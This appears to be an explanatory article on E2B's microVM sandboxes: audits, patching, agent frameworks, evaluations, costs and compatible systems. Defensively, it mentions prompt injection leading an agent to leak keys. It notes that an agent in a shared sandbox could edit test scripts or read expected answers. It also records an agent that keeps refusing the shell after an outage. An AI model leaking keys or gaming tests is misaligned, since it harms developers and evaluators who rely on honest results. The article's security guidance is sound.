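The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a key, so E2B Cloud customers trust E2B with the contents of these requests as well as the stored secret. E2B is also testing short-lived identity tokens in private beta. A stolen token soon stops working, while an ordinary key may last for years.

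### What an audit establishes

E2B has a SOC 2 Type II report, a standard audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data. E2B says an independent auditor tested whether its security controls worked throughout a set period, not just whether their design was adequate on one day. It also says that SOC 2 doesn't certify a product.

The report is therefore evidence about E2B's procedures, such as how it restricts its employees' access to production systems. It doesn't show that Firecracker has no undiscovered flaws, or that a customer has chosen sensible egress rules. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, checks more directly whether the boundary holds. E2B commissions such tests but shares the results only under a confidentiality agreement.

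E2B forbids probing or scanning its hosted service without written consent, but outsiders can install the open-source version and test that. This can reveal errors in the code, but not how E2B has configured its own hosts.

In bring-your-own-cloud (BYOC) deployments, the audit covers E2B's software and control plane, but the customer is responsible for securing their own cloud account. E2B now also offers BYOC on Microsoft Azure.

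### What a self-hosting team must patch

A self-hosting team is responsible for operating the whole cluster, as E2B's *BYOC (Bring Your Own Cloud)* points out, so it has to follow security notices for several layers:

- **The host's kernel.** It includes KVM, so a flaw there can undermine the boundary around every sandbox on the machine. The team also needs the processor maker's updates against leaks between programs.
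- **Firecracker.** E2B labels its custom builds with a release and the start of a code version's identifier. The team can use this label to check whether a build contains a particular fix. It should also check whether it uses the optional PCI transport, and who can write to the jailer's folders if it runs the jailer.
- **Templates.** The team has to rebuild them to get a newer guest kernel or corrected packages, then replace long-lived sandboxes that started from the old versions.
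- **The services around the sandboxes.** The orchestrator, proxies, databases and cluster software all need updates. An attacker who controls the orchestrator controls the microVMs without having to escape from one.

Installing a new version of Firecracker doesn't patch microVMs that are already running. Their Firecracker processes keep running the old code until they exit, so the team has to stop or pause those sandboxes to complete the update.

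## Use in agent frameworks, training and evaluations

An agent can run inside its sandbox, or it can run elsewhere and send commands to the sandbox. This choice determines which keys the agent's code can reach, and therefore what a hostile web page could trick the agent into leaking.

A developer can run an agent inside a sandbox by starting the sandbox from a template that includes the agent. E2B has templates for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Amp and OpenCode. The agent contacts its model over the internet, and edits files and runs commands in the sandbox. This takes little setup, and the agent keeps its usual tools. However, any code the agent writes can access a model provider key stored in the sandbox. E2B's egress proxy could supply the key from outside. The developer also can't block all internet traffic, because the agent needs to reach its model.

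To keep the agent outside, the developer separates the sandbox from the harness, the program around the model. The harness calls the model, passes its requests to the right tools, asks people for approval and keeps track of the run. Two OpenAI products put the harness in different places:

| Arrangement | Model runs on | Harness runs on | Generated code runs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex in a template | Model provider's servers | The sandbox | The sandbox |
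| OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenAI's servers | The developer's own machines | The sandbox |
| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers | The sandbox |

### OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is an open-source library for building agents. In April 2026, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) added sandboxes to it, with built-in support for E2B and six other providers. This example, without its imports and the async function around it, gives an agent a sales file to chart:

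```python
session = await E2BSandboxClient().create(
    manifest=Manifest(entries={"sales.csv": File(content=sales_csv)}),
    options=E2BSandboxClientOptions(
        sandbox_type=E2BSandboxType.E2B,
        allow_internet_access=False,
    ),
)
await session.start()

analyst = SandboxAgent(
    name="Sales analyst",
    model="gpt-6-astra",
    instructions="Use only the files in the workspace.",
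)
result = await Runner.run(
    analyst,
    "Chart last quarter's sales by region.",
    run_config=RunConfig(sandbox=SandboxRunConfig(session=session)),
)
await session.shutdown()
```

The manifest lists the files the sandbox starts with. `Runner.run()` then repeats a short loop:

1. The harness, in the developer's application, sends the task to the model.
2. The model replies with a shell command or a change to a file.
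3. The harness passes this to the sandbox through E2B's client.
4. The sandbox carries it out, and the harness returns the output to the model.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of another command. The sandbox never receives the OpenAI or E2B keys, and it doesn't need internet access because only the harness calls the model. OpenAI recommends this separation because developers should expect prompt injection and data theft attempts.

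The separation also helps with long tasks because the harness keeps its own record of the run. If a sandbox fails, the SDK can continue in a new one from the last checkpoint. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a "snapshot" means saved workspace files, whereas E2B's full snapshots also include memory and running programs. An agent that had started a web server would therefore have to restart it after a restore from files alone.

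The agent's definition doesn't name a sandbox provider, so a developer can test the same agent in Docker on a laptop, then change the client and its options to use E2B. They can switch from E2B to a competitor just as easily.

One agent can also coordinate several others. In an example from E2B's *OpenAI Agents SDK*, three agents, each in a separate sandbox, review a program's user interface, server code and change history. A fourth agent, which has no sandbox, combines their findings.

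### OpenAI's Agents API

With the Agents API, OpenAI also runs the harness, which is the same one its coding agent Codex uses. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the API's public beta on September 10. Developers can use a sandbox hosted by OpenAI or bring one from E2B or another provider.

A developer who supplies their own sandbox also has to run an executor in it, which OpenAI's *Architecture* describes as the program that carries out the harness's commands. The developer's application starts and stops the sandbox but doesn't have to forward each command.

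E2B's *OpenAI Agents API* includes a version in which the application never contacts E2B. A small controller program, which also runs in an E2B sandbox, waits for notifications from OpenAI. When a session needs a machine, the controller creates a sandbox and starts the executor, which connects to OpenAI. E2B's test task, writing a short file and reading it back, takes about 40 seconds in a new session. Starting the microVM takes a tiny part of that time, so starting it faster would barely shorten the wait. Later tasks in the same session start immediately.

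The executor needs an OpenAI key, and the agent's code can read it. E2B therefore tells developers to give the executor a restricted key that can only list models. The key that creates sessions should stay out of these sandboxes.

Dividing the work between two companies also creates new ways to fail:

- Deleting a session at OpenAI doesn't stop its sandbox, so the developer has to shut that down separately.
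- The controller expires after an hour unless the developer extends it, and OpenAI's notifications can't wake it. New sessions then fail after five minutes.
- If a sandbox pauses or stops, OpenAI may take about three minutes to notice. A task sent in that time runs without a shell, and the agent may go on refusing to use the shell afterwards.

E2B documents integrations with Claude Managed Agents, LangChain Deep Agents, Google ADK and CrewAI. Devin Outposts lets a company run the coding agent Devin in E2B sandboxes in its own cloud account, where Devin can reach private code and internal services.

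### What evaluations and training need

An evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks and scores the results. For a fair comparison of two models, every attempt has to start from the same files and software and have no access to other attempts. For example, if the task is to repair a program that fails its tests, an agent that starts on the machine where an earlier attempt finished may find the program already repaired.

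Starting each attempt in a new sandbox from the same template prevents this. But if the sandbox has internet access, a package that the agent downloads may have changed since the last attempt, or the agent may find a published solution. Developers can avoid both problems by installing the packages in the template and blocking internet access.

Reinforcement learning also requires running untrusted programs, but in much larger numbers. To train a model to program, a system has it write many solutions to a problem, runs each one against tests and turns the results into a reward. Training then makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. The model can't be trained on a solution until its reward is ready, so slow test runs delay training.

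E2B's case studies describe two uses from 2025, one in training and one in evaluation. Hugging Face ran generated code in parallel sandboxes to compute rewards for Open R1, its open reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. LMArena used E2B sandboxes, rather than its own servers, to run the websites in its web-development arena, where two models build a website from the same request and a visitor votes for the better one.

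A microVM can't protect an evaluation's score if the tests are in the agent's sandbox, because the agent may be able to edit the test script or read the expected answers. Evaluators can avoid this by adding the tests after the agent has finished or by running them in another sandbox.

### Which evaluation tools support E2B

Harbor, a framework from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, supports E2B as one of twelve cloud providers. A Harbor task consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script. Each attempt produces a reward, so researchers can use the same tasks for evaluation and training. When the model and the sandboxes both run in the cloud, the researcher's computer mostly waits, so it can manage far more attempts at once than it has processor cores. Harbor's example runs 32 concurrent attempts on Daytona, another provider.

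Harbor lets an agent run inside or outside its environment. Most of its ready-made agents run inside, but its reference agent, Terminus-2, runs outside and works by sending keystrokes to a terminal.

NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, a library for reinforcement learning environments, can also create its sandboxes through E2B's SDK, according to NVIDIA's *E2B Provider*. Arize's evaluation tool Phoenix can run each evaluation in a new E2B microVM. This isolates code much better than Phoenix's local sandboxes but adds a network delay to every call, according to Arize's *E2B*.

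Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has no ready-made E2B support. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes two built-in options, running code in Docker or directly on the evaluator's machine. In June 2026, UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* listed eight more sandbox extensions, none of them for E2B. One package, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, connects Inspect to Daytona and Modal and gives each test item a new sandbox. A team could write a similar extension for E2B, but would have to maintain it.

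### What a thousand runs cost

E2B charges $0.000014 per second for each virtual processor (vCPU) and $0.0000045 per second for each GiB of memory. A default sandbox has 2 vCPUs and 4 GiB, so it costs:

2 × $0.000014 + 4 × $0.0000045 = $0.000046 per second

A ten-minute run therefore costs 2.76 cents, and 1,000 runs cost $27.60. The plan determines how many sandboxes can run at once, and so how long the batch takes:

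| Plan | Sandboxes at once | Shortest time for 1,000 runs | Monthly fee plus usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | 20 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $27.60, covered by a one-time $100 credit |
| Pro | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $177.60 |
| Pro+ | 600 | 20 minutes | $677.60 |
| Pro++ | 1,100 | 10 minutes | $1,177.60 |

For a single batch, the larger plans cost a lot for the hour or two they save. A team that runs the batch every day for 30 days would pay $828 for usage, so the monthly fee would be a smaller share of its bill.

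E2B charges for the processors and memory it sets aside, whether or not the agent is using them. If an agent spends eight of its ten minutes waiting for its model, the developer still pays for all ten. Pausing during each wait would rarely help, because a full pause of a default sandbox takes about 16 seconds. Using a smaller sandbox saves more, and with 1 vCPU and 1 GiB of memory, the same 1,000 runs would cost $11.10. These figures exclude the model, which the developer pays for separately.

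University and nonprofit research teams that are new to E2B can apply for a one-time $20,000 credit. The credit would pay for more than 700,000 of the ten-minute runs.

### Work that doesn't fit

E2B has no GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models. In a reinforcement learning system, E2B can run the programs the model generates, but the model itself has to run elsewhere.

The published plans allow at most 8 vCPUs and 8 GiB of memory per sandbox. This is plenty for most scripts but too little for work such as analysing a very large dataset in memory. The Hobby plan includes 10 GiB of disk space and sessions of up to one hour, while Pro includes 20 GiB and sessions of up to 24 hours. Enterprise customers can negotiate higher limits, with a minimum charge of $3,000 a month.

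The guest kernel also limits what can run. E2B's documentation covers a case where the firewall tool iptables fails because a kernel module is missing. E2B's minimal kernels protected against Copy Fail, but tasks that need to load their own modules or drivers probably won't work on them.

### E2B's interface on other systems

Other systems now accept commands written for E2B. Tencent's CubeSandbox accepts E2B API calls but runs the code in its own microVMs. NeMo Gym works with E2B's hosted service or, if the user enters a different address, with any compatible service. Developers can therefore switch systems without rewriting much code, but the new system may isolate that code differently.

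*Envd Sandbox*, an example from the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox, runs envd in an ordinary Linux container, so it needs neither KVM nor Firecracker. Programs can still upload files and run commands as they would on E2B, but a container isolates the code less strongly than a microVM.

In this set-up, envd also starts without requiring a password or token. The example's default network rules block most other programs in the cluster from reaching it, and the project warns users never to expose its port to a public network. By contrast, AgentENV runs envd inside Firecracker microVMs for reinforcement learning. The label "E2B-compatible" therefore describes how a program communicates with a sandbox but doesn't specify how the sandbox is isolated.

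### Is E2B the only open-source host?

E2B calls itself "the only open-source hosted microVM sandbox platform" and lists three parts: the runtime, the control plane and the managed service. The obvious rival, a Y Combinator-backed start-up called microsandbox, also gives each sandbox a microVM with its own kernel, publishes its runtime under Apache 2.0 and offers a managed cloud.

E2B isn't the only "open-source hosted microVM sandbox platform" if that means an open-source microVM runtime with a hosted version, because microsandbox is one too. E2B's claim may still hold in a narrower sense, because E2B also publishes its control plane. microsandbox describes its runtime as open source but doesn't say the same of the software that manages its cloud. This matters to a company that wants to run a whole cluster itself. For a developer who wants to run sandboxes on one machine, microsandbox has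 an advantage because it works on macOS and Windows as well as Linux, unlike E2B Embed.

### Evidence of production use

Sign-ups, downloads and integrations are weak evidence of production use. For example, OpenAI now lists ten sandbox providers for the Agents API, including AWS, and being listed doesn't show how many developers choose E2B.

Among E2B's named customers, Rogo has the most specific usage figure. It makes agents for financial institutions and keeps 10,000 to 15,000 E2B sandboxes running at once. Genspark, whose general-purpose agent has millions of users, runs each task in a separate E2B machine. Manus gives its agents 27 tools on an E2B machine in production, but E2B's summary does not include its usage volume.

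E2B published all three accounts to attract customers, and it chose which customers to feature. The accounts are good evidence that some businesses depend on E2B for live products, but they don't show how many of the teams that have tried E2B still use it.
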